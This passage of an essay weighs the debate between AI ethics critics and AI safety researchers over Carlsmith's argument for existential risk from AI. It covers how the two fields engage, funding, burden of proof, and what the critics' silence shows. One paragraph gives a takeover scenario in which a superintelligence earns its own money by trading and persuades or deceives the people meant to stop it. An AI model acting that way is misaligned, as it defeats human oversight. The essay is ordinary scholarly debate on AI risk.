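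Like the ten texts in the table, the engaged papers discuss values and governance and avoid engineering. None of the 91 papers that confront or bridge deals with making models robust against attack, a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers. The two fields overlap most directly on "value alignment", where some AI ethics authors doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target for a machine. If they're right, alignment is harder than it looks, and Carlsmith's third premise is more likely to be true.

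Carlsmith's report, the best-organized version of the AI risk argument, in turn leaves out the objection that AI ethics researchers raise most. He says in his introduction that he won't discuss how work on this risk compares with work on other issues, which is a reasonable way to keep a report to one subject.

Swoboda and colleagues made a more serious attempt to reply. They complained that rigorous academic statements of the skeptics' case hardly existed, and they had to reconstruct the arguments from newspapers and blogs. Besides the distraction argument, they addressed the idea of checkpoints. They replied that most checkpoints come too late, because a superintelligence could make its own money by trading and could persuade or deceive the people who were supposed to stop it. This reply works if the machine is far better than people at nearly everything. It is less convincing for the systems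 in Carlsmith's first premise, which only have to beat the best humans at some powerful tasks and might be bad at persuasion.

Other replies were much worse. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, a companion piece to *Views on AI aren't binary*, mentions people in AI safety dismissing the ethics researchers' concerns as dumb or as arguments about status. It also describes AI safety people who went to ethics conferences and asked why the researchers there dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The visitors may have thought this was ordinary debate, but the researchers felt interrogated and came away trusting them less.

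AI safety researchers have their own reasons for staying out of other people's venues. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports three that the AI professor David Krueger kept hearing, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me" and that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, so anyone who thinks foundation money explains the critics' silence should ask whether it also influences safety researchers.

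### Whether critics owe a rebuttal

A researcher who studies faulty welfare software has no duty to refute Carlsmith's report, which is about a different problem. A careful reply would take months, and institutes like DAIR are small. A reply would also bring more attention to a subject that many of these critics think has had too much already. They can also argue that the burden of proof is on the people who predict a catastrophe, particularly if those people want new laws or a large share of a limited budget.

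Whether a premise is true doesn't depend on who bears the burden of proof, which determines who has to persuade a legislature. Carlsmith has also done part of what these critics ask by setting out his reasons step by step and saying where he is least sure.

Because of the silence, readers can't tell a weak argument from one that nobody tried to answer. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's third premise has a serious flaw. If able critics had searched for the flaw, and had an 80% chance of finding and publishing it if it was there, their silence should lower her estimate to about 17%. If they never searched, it should stay at 50%. She hears nothing in either case. Supporters of the argument will be tempted to assume that the critics looked and failed, and opponents that the argument wasn't worth the critics' time.

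A critic can work on something else without answering the argument for existential risk. She can also claim that a grant would do more good in welfare fraud than in AI safety, as long as the claim rests on what the money could achieve. But if she calls the danger imaginary, and wants people to worry about other things for that reason, she has taken a position on the premises and should argue for it. Bender has done so for the first premise, though the 2023 statement she signed mostly did not. Similarly, an AI safety donor who dismisses biased algorithms as a minor problem should justify that view to people like Brian Russell, whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud.
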